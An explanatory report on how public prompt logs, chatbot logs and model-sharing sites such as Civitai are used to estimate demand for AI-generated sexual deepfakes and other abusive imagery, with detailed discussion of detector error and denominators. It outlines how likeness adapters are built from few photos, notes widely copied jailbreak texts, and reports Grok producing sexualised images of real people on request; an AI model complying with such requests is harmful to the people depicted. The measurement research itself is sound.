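# What public prompt collections and model-sharing sites show about demand for AI misuse

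## What counts as demand for misuse, and where can it be seen?

Demand for AI misuse means how often people want an AI system to make something abusive. Research has concentrated on sexual images of real people, other images of people made without their consent, and hateful images. Nobody can observe this demand directly, so researchers study public records of what users do. They read collections of image-generator prompts, logs of chatbot conversations, the catalogues of sites where users share AI models, boards where people ask strangers to make images for them, and social network posts that ask the site's chatbot for an image.

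The reported shares run from under 1% to 80%, and both figures can be correct because they measure different things. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined 3,872 variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, in late 2024 and found 11 (0.28%) whose purpose was to depict an identifiable person. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) looked at Civitai, the most active site for sharing open image generators. By the end of December 2024, 80% of the images there were rated "not safe for work" (NSFW), a platform's label for adult or graphic content. The first figure is a share of model files made to depict real people, while the second is a share of images rated as explicit. A base rate, the share of all items that falls in some category, therefore means little unless the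 platform, period, definition and unit of counting are given.

### How twenty photographs become a reusable likeness

A prompt is the instruction a user gives to an AI system, such as a one-line description of a picture. A base model is a complete image generator that can turn a prompt into a picture on its own. The base models in most of these studies are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise that the developer has added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

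Users reach a closed model only through the developer's website or programming interface, where the developer can filter prompts and pictures. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computer and modify it, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that these users can leave the filters off.

A prompt alone is a poor way to get a picture of a particular private person, because even a long description fits many faces. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, described this limit and a way round it. They captioned three to five photographs of a subject, such as a dog, with a rare string of characters plus the word "dog", and continued training an existing model on those pairs. The model already encoded what dogs look like asleep, from behind or in snow, so it only had to learn what set this dog apart and to link the rare string to it. To keep the model from drawing every dog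 as this one, the training also penalised errors on about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated. The procedure took about five minutes on a data-centre processor. Afterwards the model could show the dog in scenes and poses that were in none of the photographs. The test subjects were pets and objects, but the same reasoning carries over to people, because the base model already encodes faces, bodies and lighting in general and only needs the photographs to learn a particular face.

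This version of the method retrains the whole model and leaves the user with a file as large as the original. Adapters avoid both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze a language model's original weights and trained only a small correction to them. A layer of such a model is essentially a table of numbers, W, with d rows and k columns. Their method replaces W with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is very small. If d and k are both 1,000 and r is 4, there are 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. For GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte language model from OpenAI, the file for one adaptation shrank to 35 megabytes. Because the base model never changes, a user can remove an adapter or swap it for another.

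Adapters became popular among people who make images. Of the 231,252 models on Civitai that Wagner and Cetinic catalogued in January 2025, 221,304 were adapters, and only the other 9,948 could generate images on their own.

A likeness model is a model or adapter made to depict an identifiable real person; studies also call it a deepfake, celebrity or person-of-interest model. Hawkins and colleagues report that making one can take as little as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. These figures come from uploaders' descriptions, guidance on Civitai and online tutorials, not from a test. They are better read as a minimum than as typical, since some of the most popular models are described as using around 200 images.

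This complicates counting. A likeness adapter trained on no sexual photographs can still be used to make sexual pictures if the base model can draw nudity, so an innocuous file may have an abusive use. Copying a person's likeness also no longer requires an adapter. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) describes methods that extract features from a reference picture and feed them to the generator without training on the subject, though the resemblance is somewhat weaker. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that open video models can animate a single photograph. A count of likeness models misses people who use these methods instead of an adapter.

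### The categories, and where consent comes in

Sexual content is the broadest and most loosely defined category. Most studies use a platform's NSFW label, but the threshold varies. Civitai rates images PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX. Revealing clothing is rated PG-13, while R covers both partial nudity and graphic violence. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) counts everything rated R or above as NSFW. Wagner and Cetinic, in their analysis of the people depicted on the same site, count everything above PG, so a picture of someone in revealing clothes is NSFW in their study but not in the other. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) extends the label to hate, self-harm, harassment and illegal activity.

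Sexual pictures of invented adults are not in themselves abuse. They depict no real person, so nobody's consent is missing. Hawkins and colleagues accordingly labelled "sexual" and "deepfake" models separately and let the labels overlap. Wagner and Cetinic would not leave the matter there: they argue that a mass of hypersexualised women, real or not, normalises objectification and may drive women off the platform. That is a serious claim about the culture of a site. It is still a different wrong from using a particular woman's face, and a statistic that mixes the two cannot tell anyone how common either is. (Sexual imagery of children is a separate category, to which the point about invented adults does not extend.)

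Images of real people are hard to classify for the opposite reason, since an inoffensive picture may have been made without the person's consent. Hugging Face's content policy, as Hawkins and colleagues quote it, forbids content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", whether or not it is sexual. Civitai at that time prohibited suggestive depictions of real people but tolerated models of a real person's likeness if their sample images were not suggestive. It has since banned all deepfakes of real people.

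Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) falls where the two categories overlap. It consists of sexual or sexualised images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. The term also covers real photographs, but the research on prompts and models concerns AI-generated images. Studies differ in what they count. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, include pictures that sexualise someone through a change of clothes or pose, whereas Cui and colleagues look for sexually explicit material.

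Legal definitions are narrower. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), as published by GovInfo, defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud or coercion. It counts a synthetic image as a "digital forgery" only if it is an intimate depiction that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The news outlet The 19th (2025) gives the example of a viral fake video of one public figure licking another's feet, which might not qualify. An obviously artificial sexual picture of a real colleague presumably would not qualify either, though a researcher would count it as NCII. In the European Union, a ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual and intimate content applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

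Whichever definition is used, the data rarely show whether someone consented. Fontana and colleagues could not verify who was asking for a picture, so they used the grammar of the request to judge whether the user was writing as the person in the photograph or about somebody else. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy.

Hateful imagery demeans people for their race, religion, sex or a similar trait, and it need not depict a real individual. Several well-known sets of "unsafe prompts" are not records of demand. One of the sets in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) began as posts on an anonymous forum, whose writers were arguing with each other, not instructing an image generator. Earlier researchers kept the posts that a toxicity classifier flagged, then those that read like picture captions, and finally the 500 most descriptive. Such a set is useful for testing a filter, but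 it can't show how often people ask for hateful pictures, because every prompt in it was selected for being toxic.

### What one row of each record contains

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), the best-known collection of image prompts, contains 14 million images and 1.8 million distinct prompts from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat platform. Each row contains the prompt, image, settings, time, a scrambled username and two automatic scores for unsafe content. The collection is valuable because it links each request to its result. But the server's rules forbade NSFW and hateful images, so the collection reflects what people typed where such requests could get them into trouble. *ImageGem* (2025) draws on Civitai instead and includes other users' reactions to the images.

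Chatbot logs such as *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) record conversations turn by turn. Between April 2023 and May 2024, *WildChat* offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to logging. It contains about a million conversations, each with its time, the user's country and a scrambled IP address. The addresses identify users only roughly, because several people can share one and one person can have several. People who accept logging in return for free, nearly anonymous access may also differ from other chatbot users, though it is hard to say in which direction.

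Model-sharing sites publish a catalogue. Each entry typically gives a model's name, uploader, date, base model, tags, description, likes and number of downloads; Civitai's entries also have a flag for a "person of interest". Hugging Face reports monthly downloads and Civitai lifetime downloads, so their figures are not directly comparable. Descriptions on Civitai may not state a model's sexual purpose, because the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to be vague about it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore had to look for hints in the tags.

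A catalogue row also shows little of what a model can do once it is released. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, stress that a model both contains content and works as an open-ended tool. They describe a researcher who in 2022 trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for far-right hate, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, which eventually blocked access. The catalogue records that model as one upload, although the chatbot he built from it had posted more than 30,000 messages on the forum.

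On request boards, people ask others to make content for them. Civitai ran a paid board where users posted requests, called "bounties", and offered a reward for filling them. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Their dataset records each bounty's title, description, example images with explicitness ratings, type of item requested (such as an image or an adapter), and number of entries, as well as whether it ended in an award or expired. They present the data as a measure of what the marketplace permits, not of anyone's personal intent. Cui and colleagues followed a free, anonymous board for 41 days in early 2026. Each request and the finished images appear in the same public thread, so both demand and supply are visible.

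Public requests to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, are the newest kind of record. Each row in the data that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March 2026 contains up to three posts: the earlier post that gives the context, the user's request, and Grok's public reply with any picture it generated. The data don't include private use of Grok or posts deleted before collection.

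### From asking to harm

Writers use these records to support claims about what people ask for, upload, and download, what the system produces, and who suffers harm. These claims are easy to confuse, even though they differ greatly.

A request shows that someone wanted something enough to type it, but not why, and one user can make the same request many times. Uploads measure supply, which a few people can dominate. Hawkins and colleagues found that a single account had uploaded 975 of the roughly 34,000 celebrity models on Civitai. A download shows interest in a tool, but not how it was used, because that happened on a private computer. Hawkins and colleagues accept that these sites cannot provide statistics on how much NCII people generate.

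The prompt also doesn't determine the output. The same words can produce a safe or an unsafe picture depending on the model and the random starting noise, and a chatbot may refuse. Harm is even further removed from the prompt. Fontana and colleagues did not measure resharing or what victims went through. For that, they cite McGlynn and colleagues, who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and documented isolation and social rupture.

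A hypothetical case illustrates the gaps. In 2024, Martin wants sexual pictures of a colleague. He posts a bounty for an adapter that reproduces her face, attaching twenty ordinary photographs and mentioning nothing sexual. A stranger trains the adapter, uploads it and collects the reward. Martin and thirty other people download it. At home, Martin makes 200 explicit pictures and sends one to a private group chat, and someone in the chat shows it to the colleague.

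| What happened | Where it leaves a public trace | What a researcher would count |
|---|---|---|
| Martin posts his request | Request board | One likeness request, apparently non-sexual |
| The stranger uploads the adapter | Model-sharing catalogue | One likeness model |
| Martin and thirty others download it | Model-sharing catalogue | 31 downloads, purpose unknown |
| Martin makes 200 explicit pictures | Nowhere | Nothing |
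| He shares one in a private chat | Nowhere | Nothing |
| The colleague sees it | Nowhere, unless she reports it publicly | Nothing |

Martin would not appear in an image prompt collection or a chatbot log. If he had instead replied to his colleague's photograph on X in early 2026 and asked Grok to sexualise it, and Grok had complied, a single row of data would hold the source photograph, the request and the resulting picture. Fontana and colleagues describe the older route as four steps: get a tool, get a photograph, generate in private, distribute. On X these steps happen in a single public act, so researchers and everyone else can see far more of it. But if Martin had trained the adapter himself, or used a tool that needs only one photograph, and kept everything off public sites, he could have made the same 200 pictures of his colleague without appearing in any of these records.

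## How is a rate of misuse estimated, and how far can it be wrong?

Researchers estimate a rate of misuse from public records in six steps. They choose a population, draw a sample from it, define what counts as misuse, label the items, check some of the labels by hand, and divide the number of items labeled as misuse by a total. Any of these steps can change the estimate by more than its published margin of error.

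In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed most of these steps to find image models whose makers advertise them for harmful uses. Their population was eight model-sharing sites, with data up to May 2026. They defined harm as anything the policies of seven of the sites forbid or restrict (the eighth publishes no policy). This gave ten categories, including sexual content, likenesses of real people and infringement of intellectual property. They searched the sites with 99 keywords and kept 42,906 candidates. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, picked out 28,948 that generate images from text, then assigned each one to categories based on its page. It put 23,947 in at least one harmful category.

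The keywords came from the sites' own lists of restricted material, so harmless models had little chance of entering the pool. Dividing the last number by the one before gives 83%, but for this reason that figure is not a rate of misuse. The 23,947 is a useful count, but there is no suitable total to divide it by.

The hand checks were good by the standards of this field. At each stage, two experts labelled 500 randomly chosen models. Every model that GPT-5 had accepted as an image generator was one, but it had identified only about 90% of the image generators, so about 3,000 were never tested for harm. Of the harm labels GPT-5 assigned, 88% were correct, and it assigned 94% of the labels that the experts did. These averages are weak evidence of its accuracy on rare categories, though. GPT-5 labelled only one model as hateful, and a random sample of 500 would almost certainly miss it.

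Fontana and colleagues have a proper denominator for their Grok study because they sampled conversations before labelling them. Ten accounts opened Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the latest twenty or so conversations. This is close to a random sample, but the accounts saved about the same number at every visit, so a conversation from a busy hour was less likely to be saved than one from a quiet hour. If requests to sexualise photographs make up a larger share of conversations in quiet hours, the estimate will be slightly too high.

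### Moving the line on Civitai

Definitions alone can change a rate a great deal, as the two cut-offs for NSFW on Civitai show.

| Level | What Civitai puts there | Wagner and Cetinic | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG | Nothing adult | Safe | Safe |
| PG-13 | Revealing clothing, violence, light gore | NSFW | Safe |
| R | Adult themes, partial nudity, graphic violence and death | NSFW | NSFW |
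| X | Graphic nudity, adult objects and settings | NSFW | NSFW |
| XXX | Overtly sexual or disturbing graphic content | NSFW | NSFW |

If 20 of 100 pictures were rated PG, 30 PG-13 and 50 R or higher, 80% would be NSFW under the first definition and 50% under the second.

The 80% that Wagner and Cetinic report uses the wider definition and covers images posted in December 2024. The share is 76% for all 40.6 million images since November 2022. Ghosh and colleagues classed 43% of Civitai's bounties as NSFW, counting ratings of R and above. The gap can't be attributed to the definition alone, because one study counts posted images and the other counts requests. But a stricter definition does lower the share within the bounties, where only 17% had an example image rated XXX.

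Researchers can misstate the threshold behind their own figures. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) reports that the share of Civitai images rated "above PG13" rose from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. A later table by Wagner and Cetinic gives almost identical figures for the same months but defines them as everything above PG. The two descriptions can't both be right. The later one lists the levels it includes, so the earlier figures probably include PG-13 as well, and a reader who took them at face value would overestimate the share of images rated R or higher.

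Civitai's own ratings come from a combination of Amazon's image-recognition service, other unspecified classifiers and manual review, according to Wagner and Cetinic. They cite evidence that such classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. They estimate that women outnumber men by about six to one in Civitai's images, so this error would raise the site's NSFW share.

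Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's ratings with OpenAI's moderation tool, which OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes as a free classifier for text and images. The tool flagged at least one image in 31% of the bounties that had images, while about 44% were NSFW by Civitai's ratings. The two systems agreed on 77% of bounties, but they would have agreed on 52% if each had flagged its share at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.77 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

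When Ghosh and colleagues counted R as safe, agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.63. (Those two figures imply that roughly a third of the bounties had an image rated X or XXX.) They conclude that Civitai's labels are the more conservative. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether R counts as safe, but the two systems still label 16% of bounties differently when it does. Neither system's labels are ground truth, so a rate based on one of them should name the system.

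### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Suppose the definition is settled and a detector labels every item. Its sensitivity is the share of abusive items that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone. Call these s and c, and let t be the true rate of abuse and f the share of items flagged. The flagged items are the abusive ones it catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

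f = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in t gives

f = t × (s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

and therefore

t = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation and points out that it fails when s equals 1 − c. The detector then flags the same share of abusive items as harmless ones, so the denominator is zero and the flagged rate carries no information about the true rate.

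The correction matters most when abuse is rare. If 100 of 10,000 prompts (1%) are abusive, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless prompts, which is 495. In total it flags 590 prompts, or 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. The formula gives the true rate: (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.9 = 1%.

But that only works if the researcher knows the specificity almost exactly. Here is what the same 5.9% becomes under slightly different assumptions, with sensitivity held at 95%:

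| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.1% |
| 95% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.1% |
| 97% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 4.2% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 85% instead of 95% only moves the estimate from 1% to 1.1%. Specificity matters more because nearly all the items are harmless, so a small change in the share of them that the detector flags can outweigh a much larger change in the share of harmful items it flags.

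Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how little data such an estimate can depend on. Of 225 pregnant women surveyed in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and about −1% with two. Its reported standard error, 3.7 percentage points, is larger than the 2.4% estimate.

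*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) splits this uncertainty into three parts, which come from the main sample, the sensitivity study and the specificity study. In the HIV example, about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people, so testing more of the main population would barely reduce it. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) object in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that users of the formula often treat the two error rates as known when they are estimates too. The same calculations apply to a study of prompts. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within half a percentage point either way, a researcher would have to label about 7,300 harmless prompts by hand.

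Language models that label data have the same problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs in the calibration set. That is a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction turns any flagged rate below 3.2% into zero. Many of the rates that misuse researchers want to measure are no higher than 3.2%.

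A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked automated transaction agents and raised no alarms on one batch. If the flagged rate is zero and specificity is perfect, the correction formula returns zero whatever the sensitivity, so it can't account for missed cases. The paper also warns that the formula needs sensitivity and the flagged rate in the same unit. Its sensitivity estimate, about 20%, came from counting patterns of failure, while the flagged rate counted single turns of conversation.

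### What a hand-checked sample can tell

Researchers often estimate a detector's error rates by checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items. This saves effort when abuse is rare, but the raw counts don't show the detector's sensitivity in the whole population.

Suppose the detector misses half the abuse in the same 10,000 prompts. It flags 50 abusive prompts and 495 harmless ones, and the other 50 abusive prompts are among the 9,455 it doesn't flag. If a researcher checks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged prompts, on average she will find 18 abusive ones in the first group and one in the second. Since 18 of the 19 came from the flagged group, the detector appears to have a sensitivity of 95%, though the real figure is 50%. The estimate is too high because flagged prompts make up half the sample but only about 5% of the population, so the sample underrepresents the abusive prompts that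 the detector missed.

She can undo this by weighting each group by its true size. The 18 then stand for about 49 abusive prompts and the one stands for about 47, which gives a sensitivity of 51% and a true rate of about 1%. But half of that estimate rests on a single prompt. If she had found none in the unflagged group, the estimated rate would have been 0.5%, and if she had found two, it would have been 1.4%. She can reduce this uncertainty by checking far more of the unflagged items.

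Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors over the user turns in *WildChat*. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of turns, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Both tools flagged only 3.73%, while at least one flagged 10.46%. The researchers checked by hand items that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each tool therefore missed a good deal of toxic content that the other caught, and this comparison can't measure how much both missed.

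The overlap allows a rough estimate of the true rate. OpenAI's tool caught 46% of what Detoxify flagged (3.73 out of 8.12). If it catches the same share of all toxic turns, and all its flags are correct, then its 6.05% implies a true rate of about 13%. The true rate could be higher, because both tools probably miss the same subtle cases, or lower, because some of their flags are wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues had a related difficulty counting bounties for deepfakes. GPT-4.1 flagged 346 candidates, and a human annotator rejected 23, leaving 323. This review removed false alarms but could not find requests the model had missed. For bounties with explicit images, the model was given only the titles and descriptions, because it refused prompts containing such pictures. The count of 323 is therefore more likely too low than too high. The researchers also used only one annotator, to limit exposure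 to disturbing material.

Human review can lower an estimate substantially. The model that Fontana and colleagues used flagged 5.3% of the conversations in which Grok produced an image, but their estimate fell to about 3% after human annotation.

### Prompts, people and denominators

If 100 users write 1,000 prompts, and two of them write all 50 of the abusive ones, the rate of misuse is 5% of prompts and 2% of users. A company needs the prompt rate to plan its filtering, while the user rate describes how common the behaviour is among its customers.

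Real logs also show that ranking prompts by number of uses can give a different order from ranking them by number of users. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven widely copied "jailbreaks", texts meant to get a chatbot to break its own rules. The most frequent appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. The second most frequent appeared 2,337 times but came from 531 users, more than twice as many.

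The choice of denominator matters just as much. Fontana and colleagues found about 1,500 conversations in which Grok produced NCII. That is 3% of the conversations with a generated image, but only about 0.07% of the two million public conversations they collected, most of which did not involve images. Both percentages are accurate, so someone could quote the first to alarm the public or the second to reassure it.

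Grouping items also raises the estimated rate. Ghosh and colleagues gave each bounty the rating of its most explicit example image. If one image in five were rated R or higher, and each bounty had five randomly chosen images, about two-thirds of the bounties would count as NSFW. Images in the same bounty tend to resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, though always upward.

Published work sometimes switches from one unit of counting to another. People often generate many pictures from the same words, so *DiffusionDB* has far more images than distinct prompts. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (Asadchy and Schich, 2024) reports that 67.8% of the prompts about a man or a woman in this collection describe women. The counts it gives, 1,606,013 for women and 779,200 for men, add up to more than the collection's 1.8 million distinct prompts. They must be counts of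 images or include repeated prompts, and a few prolific users could account for much of the difference between the two counts.

### What the record leaves out or adds

All of this concerns items in the dataset. Items missing from it can affect the estimated rate more, and no formula based on the detector's errors can correct for them.

A site's rules usually lower its rate of misuse. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) contrasts the strict moderation behind *DiffusionDB*, collected over two weeks in October 2022, with Civitai's looser rules. This difference in moderation explains part of the gap in explicit content between the two. The mix of users also matters, since the *DiffusionDB* server attracted early adopters. Strict rules on one site can raise the rate on a more permissive one if people who want forbidden material move there.

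Self-selection tends to lower the measured rate when users choose what to publish, because few people share a conversation that embarrasses them. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 chatbot conversations that users had shared by public link. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user turns there, compared with 6.05% in *WildChat*. Anonymous access probably raises the rate, since *WildChat*'s users had no account to lose.

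Yan and colleagues stress a different bias, that people may behave better when they know researchers are recording them. That is plausible, but it would have lowered the rate in *WildChat*, where users had to consent to recording, and *WildChat* has the higher rate. Something else must have outweighed any such effect, but the comparison can't show whether it was anonymity, the reluctance to share, or the different periods and chatbots. Yan and colleagues also compare their 2.9% with 3.08% for another chatbot log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. The 3.08% comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples, so its margin of error is close to a percentage point, much larger than the difference between the two rates.

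Deletion lowers the estimated rate if abusive material disappears faster than the rest, as it should where moderation works. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images for 1,436 of their 51,477 image conversations, probably because users or X had removed them. These were under 3% of the sample, but if all of them had contained NCII, the overall rate would have been nearly 6% instead of 3%. The true rate is surely well below that, though the 1,436 don't include conversations that disappeared before the researchers' first visit.

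Duplicates inflate counts. Wang and colleagues count each version of a model, and each copy on another site, as a separate entry. More than a third of their 23,947 entries come from one archive site, all of them copied from elsewhere. Duplicates inflate the share of files that are abusive only if people copy abusive files more often than harmless ones.

Missing tags and disguised wording both lead to undercounting. In Hawkins and colleagues' data on about 34,440 celebrity models on Civitai, tags suggesting sexual use appeared more than 5,000 times, while the word "sex" appeared only 722 times in the descriptions. The tags include milder words, so the two counts aren't equivalent, but a researcher who searched only the descriptions would have missed a great deal. Keyword searches can also overcount. Wang and colleagues found 12 models that a search for political content would have wrongly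 counted, because their pages contained long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases unrelated to the models. The developers had added the phrases to trace stolen copies, and perhaps to get those copies removed from strictly moderated sites.

Private use on home computers is the largest gap in the data. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues note that Civitai's data include only images that users chose to post, and they expect the number generated to be much higher. Any total based on public posts is therefore too low. It is less clear whether a share is too low or too high. People presumably keep their most incriminating pictures private, which makes the public share of NCII too low, but they also don't post many dull failed attempts, which makes it too high.

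Epidemiologists can sometimes correct for such gaps. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant women refused the test, and Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled them in age, education, drinking and sex work. They could do this because the women who refused had still answered the questionnaire. Researchers have no such information about people who generate pictures at home, so they have no basis for choosing the weights.

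## How often do people use image generators for sexual content?

How often people use image generators for sexual content depends mostly on the service. NSFW requests made up at most a few per cent of prompts on the official Stable Diffusion server, which forbade sexual content. Civitai allowed it, and about four in five images posted there in late 2024 were rated above PG. Neither figure is representative of image generation as a whole.

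### Early collections, made under a ban

*DiffusionDB*, the collection of 14 million images from that server, is one of the oldest large records. *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) dates it to twelve days in August 2022. The sample rows in the original paper fit those dates better than the October date in *Patterns of Creativity*.

Wang and colleagues, who compiled *DiffusionDB*, scored prompts with a classifier that estimates the probability of several kinds of unsafe text, using the higher of the "toxic" and "sexually explicit" probabilities. An insult with no sexual content could therefore score highly. They scored images with a classifier that sorts pictures into five types, adding up the probabilities of the three sexual ones. They left the choice of threshold to other researchers but used 0.5 in their own accuracy test, and they call the share scoring above it "small".

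That test suggests that roughly 4.5% of the prompts and 1.3% of the images in the collection are NSFW. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,000 prompts by hand, half of them flagged by the detector and half not. Of the flagged prompts, 36% really were NSFW. The detector had caught 96% of the NSFW prompts in this sample, or 67% after they weighted the misses to match the full collection, so they must have multiplied the misses by about 11. If that is the ratio of unflagged to flagged prompts, the detector flagged one prompt in 12, or 8.3%. Since 36% of those were NSFW, the detector correctly flagged 3.0% of all prompts. That is only 67% of the NSFW prompts, which puts the full share at about 4.5%. The same steps give the estimate for images, of which they labelled 5,000.

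The ban presumably lowered both numbers, since 4.5% is the share of prompts written despite it. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter also blurred images it detected as NSFW, and moderators removed others, which probably explains part of the gap between prompts and images.

Zheng and colleagues collected 6.8 million images that 95,000 people made on Artbreeder, a site for AI art, between July 2022 and May 2024. They plotted the images' NSFW scores beside those of four other collections: *DiffusionDB*, AI images posted on Twitter, pictures from the web, and artworks. They conclude that most of the five, particularly the AI-generated ones, contain "a substantial amount of potentially NSFW content". *DiffusionDB* is one of the AI-generated collections, but another paper describes the amount of such content in it as small. Comparing raw scores also assumes that a detector makes the same mistakes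 on oil paintings as on photographs. That is doubtful, since about two-thirds of the images flagged in *DiffusionDB* were false alarms.

*VidProM* (2024) contains 1.67 million distinct prompts from the Discord channels of Pika, a video generator, each with six scores for unsafe content. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), a set of prompts for testing the safety of video generators, reviewed the *VidProM* prompts that scored above 0.8 and kept 2,325, so at least 0.14% of all *VidProM* prompts scored that high. The real share could be much higher, because the goal was a good test set, which didn't require keeping every prompt.

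### Civitai, where the content was allowed

The rise from 55% to 73% that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found on Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024 is based on 6.5 million posted images. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that 52,905 contributors posted these images, an average of about 124 each. The dataset contains 5.9 million prompts, but only 2.7 million after removing duplicates. Percentages based on image counts therefore give extra weight to people who run the same prompt repeatedly.

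Wagner and Cetinic extended the series to two years and found that the share of images rated above PG rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That category includes revealing clothes and non-sexual violence, so fewer than 80% of the images were sexually explicit.

Their monthly counts show when the change happened:

| Month | Images rated PG | Images rated above PG | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|---|
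| January 2023 | 15,738 | 11,051 | 41% |
| September 2023 | 162,447 | 176,758 | 52% |
| June 2024 | 609,531 | 2,358,802 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 1,134,109 | 4,405,664 | 80% |

The share rose from 41% to 80% in two years, but not steadily. The 41% comes from a month with fewer than 27,000 images, about as many as the site received every four hours at the end of 2024. By February 2023 the share was 51%, and it stayed between 45% and 52% until September. Nearly all of the later rise took place in the nine months to June 2024. After that the share levelled off at around 80%, although the number of images almost doubled.

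TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* says that Civitai moved all mature content to a separate site in April 2026, largely under pressure from payment processors. If so, extending the series to the present would be difficult, because the share of mature content on either site alone is no longer comparable with the earlier figures.

### Why the share rose

PG images increased in every month of 2023 and 2024 except September 2023. Between that month and June 2024, they nearly quadrupled, while images above PG grew thirteenfold. The growing share of images above PG therefore can't be explained simply by people who made harmless pictures leaving for other tools.

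It's still possible that people who wanted harmless pictures increasingly chose other tools and never came to Civitai. Given how many NSFW images people posted in June 2024, Civitai would have needed about 1.6 million more PG images that month to keep its NSFW share at 52%. Its data can't show whether people were making those images elsewhere. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues suggest that people who want NSFW content may gravitate to open tools because services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules on it. Either shift could raise Civitai's NSFW share without changing the share across all services.

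Growing demand is the most obvious explanation, and total demand did grow. People posted about 400 times as many NSFW images in December 2024 as in January 2023. But PG images grew 72-fold over the same period, so much of the increase reflects the growth of the site. Monthly totals can't show whether the typical user came to want more explicit pictures. The dataset includes usernames, so a researcher could follow people who joined in the same month and check whether their posts became more explicit. If they didn't, the faster growth in NSFW images must have come from newcomers, or from the most explicit users posting a larger share of the total.

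Wagner and Cetinic put more weight on the site's rewards. Civitai users can tip creators in a virtual currency and vote for models to be featured in online generators, which the paper argues favours sensational content. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, provide the best evidence that NSFW images do attract more attention. They collected 2.7 million images and 87,000 models shared up to mid-December 2023, and compared average engagement for items that the site had and hadn't labelled NSFW:

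| Average per item | NSFW | Not NSFW |
|---|---|---|
| Views of an image | 1,030 | 867 |
| Favourites for an image | 3.09 | 1.89 |
| Tips for an image (units of site currency) | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Comments on an image | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Downloads of a model | 3,843 | 1,156 |

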